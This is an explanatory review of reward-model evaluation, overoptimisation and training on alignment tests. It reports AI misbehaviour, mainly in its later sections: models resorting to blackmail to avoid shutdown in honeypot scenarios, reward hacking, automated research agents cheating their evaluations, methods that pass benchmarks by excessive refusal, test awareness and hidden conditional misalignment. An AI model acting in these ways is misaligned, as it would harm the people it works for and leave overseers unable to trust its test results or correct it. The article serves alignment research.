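Developers often choose a reward model because it often agrees with raters about which of two responses is better, and then train a policy to earn high rewards from it. Agreement depends only on the order of the responses, while progress in training also depends on how far apart their rewards are. A reward model can therefore agree with raters on every pair and still train a policy very slowly. A model with only a few errors can also train a policy quickly in the wrong direction if those errors favour responses that the policy can learn to write more often.

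### Reward variance

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, traced slow training to low reward variance. For a given prompt, reward variance is the average squared difference between the reward of a response sampled from the policy and the policy's average reward. It is high when the reward model gives clearly different rewards to the responses that the policy is likely to write.

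Their main theorem gives a minimum training time. For the expected reward to rise by a fixed amount,

time ≥ constant × (reward variance at the start)^(−1/3)

where the variance is averaged over the training prompts. The bound applies to the true reward as well as to the one used in training. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is 10 times longer. The proof shows that low variance makes the gradient small and also keeps it from growing quickly. It assumes exact gradients and very small steps.

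The earlier policy has two possible responses and produces the good one with probability p. Its gradient is p(1 − p) times the difference between the two responses' rewards. The table compares two reward models at a learning rate of 0.1.

| Reward for good response | Reward for bad response | Agreement | Variance at p = 0.2 | Steps from p = 0.2 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0.16 | 130 |
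| 0.51 | 0.49 | 100% | 0.000064 | 6,500 |

Both models are perfectly accurate, but the second takes 50 times as long, more than the factor of about 14 that the theorem guarantees.

Multiplying the second model's rewards by 50 would fix this example, and GRPO does something similar when it divides by the standard deviation. Putting all reward models on the same scale, as Razin and colleagues did before comparing them, doesn't always help, because a reward model can use most of its range on responses the policy almost never writes. Suppose rewards must lie between −1 and 1, and there is a third possible response, gibberish, which the policy rarely writes. A reward model that gives the good response 1, the bad one 0.98 and the gibberish −1 ranks every pair correctly. Another that gives them 1, −1 and 0 ranks one of the three pairs incorrectly, but it pushes the policy toward the good response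 over the bad one 100 times as strongly.

Razin and colleagues proved that, for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model raises the true reward arbitrarily slowly, while another that ranks almost every pair of responses incorrectly raises it quickly. The inaccurate model does this by giving one good response a much higher reward than all the others. Policies also differ in which responses they are likely to write, so a reward model that works well for one policy may give nearly equal rewards to the responses another is likely to write.

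Best-of-n sampling doesn't have this problem. The policy generates n responses and the reward model selects the one with the highest reward, so only the order of the rewards matters. A perfectly accurate reward model is therefore always optimal here.

### A less accurate model can train faster

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM as the true reward. They trained five reward models on its judgments, varying the share of prompts for which the compared responses came from the policy. They made a sixth by compressing the true rewards without changing their order.

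| Reward model | Reward variance | Agreement on the policy's responses | Agreement on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

They then used each one to train a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, one imperfect model worked better than the true reward. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect models and sometimes fell.

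After one pass, the increase in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with agreement on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and agreement had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlation is weak evidence about reward models in general, because there were only six and one of them was built to be accurate and slow.

High reward variance alone isn't enough either. Among four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy tested, and training on it produced the largest rise in its own reward. But it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise to match.

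Some reward model errors can speed up training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies policies that get stuck on mediocre responses. Suppose a policy writes the best response 1% of the time, a mediocre one 30% of the time and bad ones otherwise, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is −0.44, and training pushes each response by its probability times the difference between its reward and that average. The push is 0.014 for the best response and 0.372 for the mediocre one, so the policy comes to write mostly the mediocre one, and the gradient then nearly vanishes. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the pushes become 0.020 and −0.006, and training moves the policy toward the best response.

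Shang and colleagues used this analysis to design a less strict version of preference agreement. It ignores a misordered pair if the wrongly favoured response scores below the policy's average reward, since training is unlikely to make such a response more probable. Across 13 reward models and four policies, this version usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary agreement, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4.

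### What benchmark scores predict

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested how well a benchmark of 1,865 prompts predicts a reward model's usefulness. On most prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with results from using the reward model to pick the best of 16 samples.

Policy training gave different results. The experiments used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard policy-gradient method. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before PPO. The best-of-16 column uses a different set of tests, so its scores aren't comparable with the PPO scores.

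| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu, similar prompts | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three built on Tulu, trained on reversed preferences | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Two built on Tulu, different prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

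Policy performance levelled off once the benchmark score reached about 50. The three Llama-based models had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at choosing among samples, but they improved the policy by at most 2.3 points. Tulu and Llama Instruct share a base model, so different post-training was enough to cause the drop. The reward could have been either flat or wrong, and we can't tell which from the final scores.

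Other comparisons have found the same weakness. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models that write out their reasons before choosing a response. The models' scores on three benchmarks differed by at most 0.6 points. A policy trained with the first model kept improving, but a policy trained with the second collapsed even though its reward kept rising. The second model had often picked the right response for a bad reason, such as the response's use of bullet points. On one benchmark, 59% of its correct choices had unsound reasons, compared with 40% for the first model.

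Counting only reward models' choices with sound reasons raised the correlation between their scores and policy results from 0.22–0.38 to 0.92–0.96. The calculation used only a handful of reward models, whose ordinary scores were too close together to predict much.

How well a reward model's benchmark score predicts policy results also depends on the benchmark. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025), agreement on one multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in policy results across 17 reward models, while agreement on the paper's own benchmark explained over 60%. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the rank correlation with PPO results was 0.37 for the paper's own benchmark and 0.03 and 0.14 for two others.

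### Goodhart's law and overoptimisation

Goodhart's law is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. A reward model becomes a target as soon as policy training begins, so 92% agreement may not prevent harm.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three responses. The policy writes the first two 49% of the time each, and their true qualities are 0.9 and 0.6. It writes the third 2% of the time, with a true quality of 0.4, but the reward model gives it the highest reward. Suppose the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The reward model then correctly orders 92% of pairs of different responses sampled from the policy. The table shows the optimal policy for several values of β, the weight on the KL penalty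 for moving away from the starting policy.

| Policy | Share of third response | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2% | 0.454 | 0.743 |
| β = 0.1 | 9% | 0.525 | 0.818 |
| β = 0.05 | 23% | 0.559 | 0.780 |
| β = 0.02 | 86% | 0.626 | 0.471 |

Quality improves at first because the policy drops the 0.6 response. Quality then falls as the policy shifts to the response it once rarely produced, while the reward keeps rising. Researchers call this decline overoptimisation.

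Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model standing in for human raters. They trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences. They then optimised against each proxy and tracked the gold reward. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b as fitted constants, the curves were

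Best-of-n: gold reward = d × (a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (a − b·log d)

For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b). With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which takes about 150 samples per prompt. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their curves peaked later and higher. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

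They attribute the two constants to different kinds of error. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of gold reward on average. Gold reward then rises more slowly than proxy reward but never falls. It falls only if the proxy's errors get worse as the policy moves away from the responses the proxy was trained on. For example, longer answers may have been better in the training data, but only up to a point.

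The gold model is a stand-in for what people want, so these experiments don't capture any difference between the two. The decline also occurs in methods that skip the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits win rates for DPO and similar methods.

### Where the curve bends

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. They model the true rewards of responses as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and prove that

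gain in true reward ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

K is the KL divergence from the starting policy, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of responses in the data that are relevant to a given prompt. K imposes a limit because a policy close to the starting one can't concentrate on the best responses. M imposes a limit because M comparisons cover at most 2M responses and provide no information about the rest. At best, the policy can pick the best relevant response in the data, and the maximum of many draws from a bell curve grows very slowly with the number of draws.

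By this formula, about 1,500 relevant comparisons support a KL divergence of 8, and each additional unit of KL multiplies the number needed by 2.7.

In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons and a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the best gold reward followed √(log M) closely (R² = 0.992). Log M fitted almost as well (R² = 0.990), so the data firmly support slow growth but not the exact formula. The theorem better explains why gains stop than why they reverse. Aouad and colleagues tested it by selecting or reweighting sampled responses, without training a policy.

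During training, performance on held-out tests can start to fall late or almost at once. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a policy on medical questions using a rubric, a checklist of what a good answer should contain. The score on a separate test peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training measure kept climbing to 72%. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model to answer legal questions using a poor reward. Between steps 15 and 45, its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%, although the KL divergence was still below 0.01. By the end of training, its answers were longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. A small KL divergence therefore does not rule out such a decline when easily changed features of style raise the reward.

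Optimizing an imperfect reward does not always make quality rise and then fall. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls this pattern inevitable for a broad class of methods such as best-of-n. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) disagrees, citing analysis in which quality may also improve steadily, decline from the start, or fall and then recover. For instance, adding the same constant to every reward makes all of them wrong but doesn't change which response best-of-n selects.

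### Flat rewards and wrong rewards need different remedies

When the reward is flat, training barely raises it, which leaves an optimisation gap. A validity gap arises when the reward is wrong, so that it rises during training but quality doesn't. Engineers can tell the two gaps apart by tracking the training reward alongside a separate measure of quality.

The remedy for a flat reward is to train on prompts whose responses differ more in reward. *MMR1* (2025) sampled prompts with high reward variance more often. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) applied a similar idea to DPO and kept only the 10% of prompts with the highest preference variance. The final win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 37.0%, compared with a peak of 36.5% when training on the full dataset, so the clearer benefit was needing less data.

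Removing partial credit can also help. Shang and colleagues trained a model to follow two formatting rules at once. When one rule was much easier at the start, rewarding each rule separately sometimes taught the model only the easier one, while rewarding it only for following both could teach both.

Stretching a wrong reward makes matters worse. In the three-response example, multiplying every reward by five has the same effect as lowering β from 0.1 to 0.02, which cuts average quality from 0.818 to 0.471. A wrong reward needs better information or less optimisation:

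- Larger reward models can help. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its reward by writing longer answers. A 72-billion-parameter one kept lengths much more stable and gave the best results on Arena-Hard.
- Developers can collect new comparisons as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues estimated that splitting training into k rounds, with a new reward model each time, would add b·d·log k to the gold reward. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) instead corrects the reward model as the policy moves away from its training data.
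- Training can treat uncertain rewards cautiously. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), choosing responses by a pessimistic estimate of their reward led to higher gold scores.

A KL penalty limits the damage from overoptimizing the reward model, but it may work no better than stopping training early. In the 2022 experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold reward at a given KL divergence was no higher with the penalty than without it. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

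### Agreement as a first filter

Preference agreement is still worth measuring because it takes far less time than training a policy. Malik and colleagues report that their benchmark runs in about eight minutes for a typical 8-billion-parameter reward model. A low score is informative, since the three models trained on reversed preferences improved the policy little or made it much worse. High scores tell us less, because among the nine well-matched models, the one that scored 49.8 produced a slightly better policy than the one that scored 68.5.

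Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the top-ranked reward model's training recipe in their own setup rather than just download the model for policy training. Developers can then measure agreement and reward variance on responses sampled from the policy they intend to train, before starting a full training run. The cutoff near 50 comes from one policy and one set of training prompts, so other teams would have to find their own.

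## Training on alignment evaluations, 2025–2026

Alignment evaluations test the policy, whereas preference agreement tests a reward model. Researchers put the policy in situations where it could lie, help with something harmful or act against the people it works for, and record what it does. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model reads a fictional company's emails and learns that the engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. Researchers call this kind of tempting scenario a honeypot. The metric is usually the share of runs in which the model misbehaves, or an average rating from another AI model that reads the transcripts.

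The misbehaviour rate on an alignment test is based on counts, so it has no usable gradient, but developers can still use the test to shape a model in three ways. They can use its grader as a reward in reinforcement learning. They can write scenarios similar to the test's and train the model to imitate good responses to them. Or they can keep the test out of the training data and use it only to choose between training methods. Any of these can produce a model that passes the test without behaving better elsewhere, much as translation models trained on BLEURT produced hotel reviews instead of translations.

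### Training data that resembles the test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to fix the blackmail problem. The researchers averaged misbehaviour rates over three honeypot tests, which gave the model chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs.

In their first attempt, they had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the test, in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI declined the unethical option. Fine-tuning on these reduced misbehaviour only to 15%.

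They then generated new responses by giving the model extra instructions, for example to be open about its uncertainty and to work within established rules, and removed these instructions before training. The new responses more often explained why the unethical option was wrong, while the old ones tended to ignore it. Misbehaviour fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with three times as much data.

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the honeypot tests |
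|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the test, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | 29 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Surprisingly, 3 million tokens of the advice data in the last row worked as well as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. In the advice data, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and asks Claude what to do. Claude has no dilemma of its own and takes no actions, so the data look quite different from the honeypots. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated audit than either model trained on the test-like data with ethical reasoning.

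The quality of the answers explains much of this. Claude drafted each piece of advice, then rewrote it while referring to the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, barely better than with no training. The reasoning in the data had a large effect on the test score, but the data's topic did not.

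Kutasov and colleagues went through many versions of their datasets and used honeypot scores to choose between them, so the honeypot tests were not strictly a held-out evaluation for the advice data. The broader audit is better evidence that the advice improved behaviour in general.

### A lower score and a weaker test

Kutasov and colleagues found that training on test-like scenarios reduced misbehaviour on the honeypots but not on separate auditing metrics. They call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it.

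Suppose a model misbehaves 20% of the time in each of 50 kinds of situation, and a test covers one of them. The test gives an accurate estimate of the overall rate. If training then reduces misbehaviour to 1% in the tested situation and leaves the other 49 unchanged, the overall rate only falls to 19.6%. The test result falls to 1%, so the developer can no longer use the test to find out how little the training helped.

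Something like this seems to have happened with a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic trained it on the synthetic honeypots, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training data, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the honeypot training.

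Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only production models that Anthropic trained on these scenarios. It instead trained Opus 4.5 on chat conversations in which users had convenient but unethical solutions available. *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5*, a commentary on that model's system card, supports the change and argues that developers should not train on synthetic honeypots if they also test with them.

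Kutasov and colleagues favour training directly on a test's distribution when the problem is narrow, such as susceptibility to one jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training). The test then covers nearly everything the developer wants to fix, so training on it can do little to widen the gap between the test score and the behaviour it is meant to measure. They regard blackmail, however, as a symptom of a much broader failure, which training on blackmail scenarios would probably leave in place.

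### Documents about well-behaved AIs

Kutasov and colleagues think the blackmail came from a gap in Claude's safety training, which was almost entirely chat. When Claude 4 models worked as agents, they fell back on what they had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, much of it probably from science fiction. In support of this, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one test when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

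They therefore trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well, none of which targeted the honeypots. Training on a large set of these documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

OpenAI had less success with a similar idea in March 2026. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports an experiment on midtraining, a stage between pretraining and the later training that teaches a model to reason. The researchers made three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini. One trained on 230,000 documents (roughly 340 million tokens) about AIs choosing a good action, another trained on the same number of documents about AIs choosing a bad one, and the third skipped midtraining. All three then had the same reasoning training.

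| Test | Result after reasoning training |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions close to the documents | Good-AI version best, bad-AI version worst |
| Chat evaluations | Both document versions similar, and as good as or better than the version without documents |
| Agent evaluations | No significant difference on average |

On one chat benchmark, the model trained on stories about bad AIs behaved better than the one trained on stories about good AIs. The researchers suggest that both sets of stories may have made alignment more prominent to the model, regardless of how the AIs in them acted.

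The two companies' results conflict less than they appear to. Blackmail was one of the few chat evaluations on which OpenAI's models trained on good-AI documents did better than those trained on bad-AI documents. OpenAI's documents described AIs in general and came from an existing dataset, while Anthropic's described Claude's character and reasons. OpenAI also left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, and followed them with reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. Anthropic followed its documents with training aimed at harmlessness, which could reinforce their effect. Neither experiment shows how well the effect of Anthropic's documents would last through a long period of training on unrelated tasks.

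### Rewarding good behaviour in general

In a later OpenAI study, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model partly on realistic conversations they had generated. The conversations covered 15 broad traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, in 12 fields, such as health, law and engineering. Each had its own criteria for a good response, which determined the reward. These conversations made up 5% of the training data, and the rest was OpenAI's usual mixture. The researchers also trained a baseline model on the usual mixture alone, with the same amount of computing.

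On a test built the same way as the training conversations, the score rose from 0.406 for the baseline to 0.607 for the trait-trained model. The more important comparison used 53 evaluations that other researchers had built independently. The trait-trained model did better than the baseline on 44 of them, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for multiple comparisons, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

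Two further experiments support the claim that the training generalised. In one, the 5% consisted only of health conversations. The resulting model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, including tests of deception and of cheating on coding tasks. On one set of impossible coding problems, which a model can pass only by cheating, the score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. The other experiment showed that exposure to the conversations wasn't enough without the trait rewards. The researchers kept the original conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following instead. This didn't significantly improve scores on any of ten representative evaluations, while the trait rewards improved scores on seven.

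The gain was smaller on prompts from real users. It averaged 3.6 points on the 16 of 53 evaluations that used such prompts, which implies about 11.5 points on the other 37. Progress on artificial tests may therefore overstate the benefit to users.

The trait-trained model also refused more requests than the baseline, 23.9% versus 13.2% in the alignment evaluations and 2.7% versus 1.5% for everyday requests. Among prompts that both models answered, the trait-trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations, so refusals don't explain all of the improvement.

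The tests and the training data may be less independent than their different formats suggest. Jagadeesh and colleagues chose the traits from recurring concerns in alignment research, which also inspired many of the tests. They accept that a deception test and a truthfulness exercise may depend on the same underlying tendency, and consider this part of their hypothesis. If so, the result is encouraging for behaviour that resembles known failures, but is weaker evidence about failures nobody has thought to test for.

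### Why selecting on a test differs from training on it

Developers can also keep a test out of the training data and the reward, and use it only to accept or reject finished models. Some alignment researchers use a simple example to argue that this is fundamentally safer.

Suppose a developer has a list of training ideas, and a random idea from it produces an aligned model 10% of the time. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. However, a small change to the weights of any misaligned model that fails would make it pass.

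| 100 models from random ideas | Aligned | Misaligned | Aligned share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Models that pass, if the test only selects | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| Models that pass, if the loss penalises failing | 10 | 90 | 10% |

If the developer tries random ideas until a model passes, Bayes' rule gives a 50% chance that this model is aligned. If the developer instead adds a penalty for failing the test to the training loss, gradient descent can make the small change that turns a misaligned model that fails into a misaligned model that passes. Nearly every model then passes, so passing carries no information about alignment and the chance stays at about 10%. The 50% follows from the assumptions, but the 10% is a judgment about what gradient descent would probably do.

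The benefit of selection depends on the quality of the ideas and the test. If only 1% of models are aligned and they are twice as likely as the others to pass, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. Real developers also use the scores of earlier attempts to choose the next idea, which is closer to optimising the score than picking ideas at random.

Other researchers reply that some tests are better used in training. Bayes' rule can be written as

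odds that a passing model is aligned = (pass rate of aligned models / pass rate of misaligned models) × odds before the test

Training on the test can push the ratio of aligned to misaligned models' pass rates down to 1, but it can also raise the prior odds that a model is aligned. In the example, selecting models that pass multiplies odds of 1 to 9 by 9, which gives even odds. Training on the test does better than selection if it raises the share of aligned models above 50%, even if every model then passes. This could happen if good behaviour early in training shapes a model's values before the model is capable enough to fake them.

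In the example, selection takes an average of 5.6 complete training runs to find a model that passes. A developer who can do only one run may prefer training that raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 30%, even though unlimited retries would raise it to 50%.

A separate objection concerns the assumption that each idea succeeds or fails independently. The ideas come from people who read the same work and share the same assumptions. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that alignment is easy and every idea works, and a 90% chance that none does. The chance that the first passing model is aligned now depends on how many models failed before it:

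| Failures before the first pass | Independent ideas | Ideas that all work or all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 50% | 1.2% |

If the developer keeps trying ideas until a model passes the test, the final model is aligned only 10% of the time on average, the same as without a test. Retrying can't help if all the ideas share the same flaw. The failures do suggest, though, that the developer needs a different kind of idea.

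### AI agents that search for training methods

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (August 2026) tested selection on a large scale in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents look for ways to fix ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier work, wrote a training program, ran it for about 30 minutes on a small open model, received a score and tried again.

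The score combined three to five benchmarks for the same failure. For each one, the evaluator computed how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which is the root of their product. Chen and colleagues chose it because it is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would have an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero.

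Several safeguards kept the benchmarks out of the training data. The agents knew the names of the scored benchmarks but never saw their test questions, and the operating system blocked their access to another benchmark, which was held out. An AI monitor read each program before it ran and rejected any that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's answers. The evaluator also disqualified methods that significantly reduced scores in general knowledge, mathematics or instruction following.

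For all ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. Chen and colleagues then used that benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so it was no longer an independent test. They therefore tested the chosen methods with Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor invents new scenarios and converses with the model over several turns. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model on almost every audit. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

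### One benchmark is not enough

Selection did not prevent overfitting when the agents had only one benchmark to optimise. In one experiment on prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the material it is processing, the best method closed 70.9% of the gap on the benchmark the agents were optimising. It closed 2.0% of the gap on a second benchmark and widened it by 11.9% on a third. The usual combined score would have been zero.

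A larger experiment on jailbreaks gave the same result. Three teams of eight agents each optimised a different benchmark, and the typical agent's best method closed between 24% and 79% of the gap. Each team's winning method made almost no difference, on average, on benchmarks the team hadn't seen. Many methods got high scores by making the model refuse more. This experiment included a check for excessive refusal, so the evaluator rejected some models, which complied with as few as 6% of harmless requests.

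Even with several benchmarks, gains on the audit levelled off before the search ended. Chen and colleagues audited methods from different points in the rankings for two failures. Petri ratings run from 1 to 10, and lower ratings are safer.

| Position in the ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
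| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Methods from the middle of the ranking were about as safe as the top-ranked methods. The safety ratings don't clearly get worse at the top, unlike the quality curves in experiments on reward model overoptimisation. The benchmarks may have provided no further useful signal, or the small models may have been close to their limits. Four methods for each failure are too few to distinguish these explanations from slow, steady improvement.

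The held-out benchmarks also differed in how demanding they were. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), another version of the study, lists them all. The prompt injection benchmark tested the model in a new setting, where it used tools. The power seeking benchmark used new games from a collection that already counted towards the score. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in half of them, but the check on general ability missed these drops because its samples were too small.

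Chen and colleagues found that agents had tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, and in ten it wrote training data that imitated a benchmark used for selection. None of the reported methods involved cheating. Chen and colleagues warn that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined one could manipulate the evaluation.

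In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the model scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, and the winning method needed only about 2,400 examples. But this experiment optimised the Petri score, so a high score is weaker evidence than in the main experiments. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether any of their improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

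### What a good average can hide

A broad test can miss a problem that training has created in one area. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that four models fine-tuned on examples of good behaviour misbehaved more on separate tests in the same area. After training on physical safety, one model's misbehaviour rate on safety questions rose from 6.9% to 18.3%. Broad alignment benchmarks showed no considerable increase. Developers therefore need fresh tests close to the training data as well as tests far from it.

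A model can also keep misbehaving in situations the standard test doesn't cover. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code, which made it misbehave on unrelated questions, and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard test, but it still gave a substantial number on two of the eight questions when the prompt included coding instructions that resembled the insecure-code data.

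Models may also sometimes recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI says this has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations, although Anthropic reported only modest effects on behaviour in its assessment of Claude Sonnet 5.

*Broadening the training set for alignment* argues that training on more kinds of situation should make good behaviour more robust. But each kind added to the training data is one fewer that developers can use for independent testing. A commenter on the proposal objects that keeping a useful held-out test is "the whole hard part".
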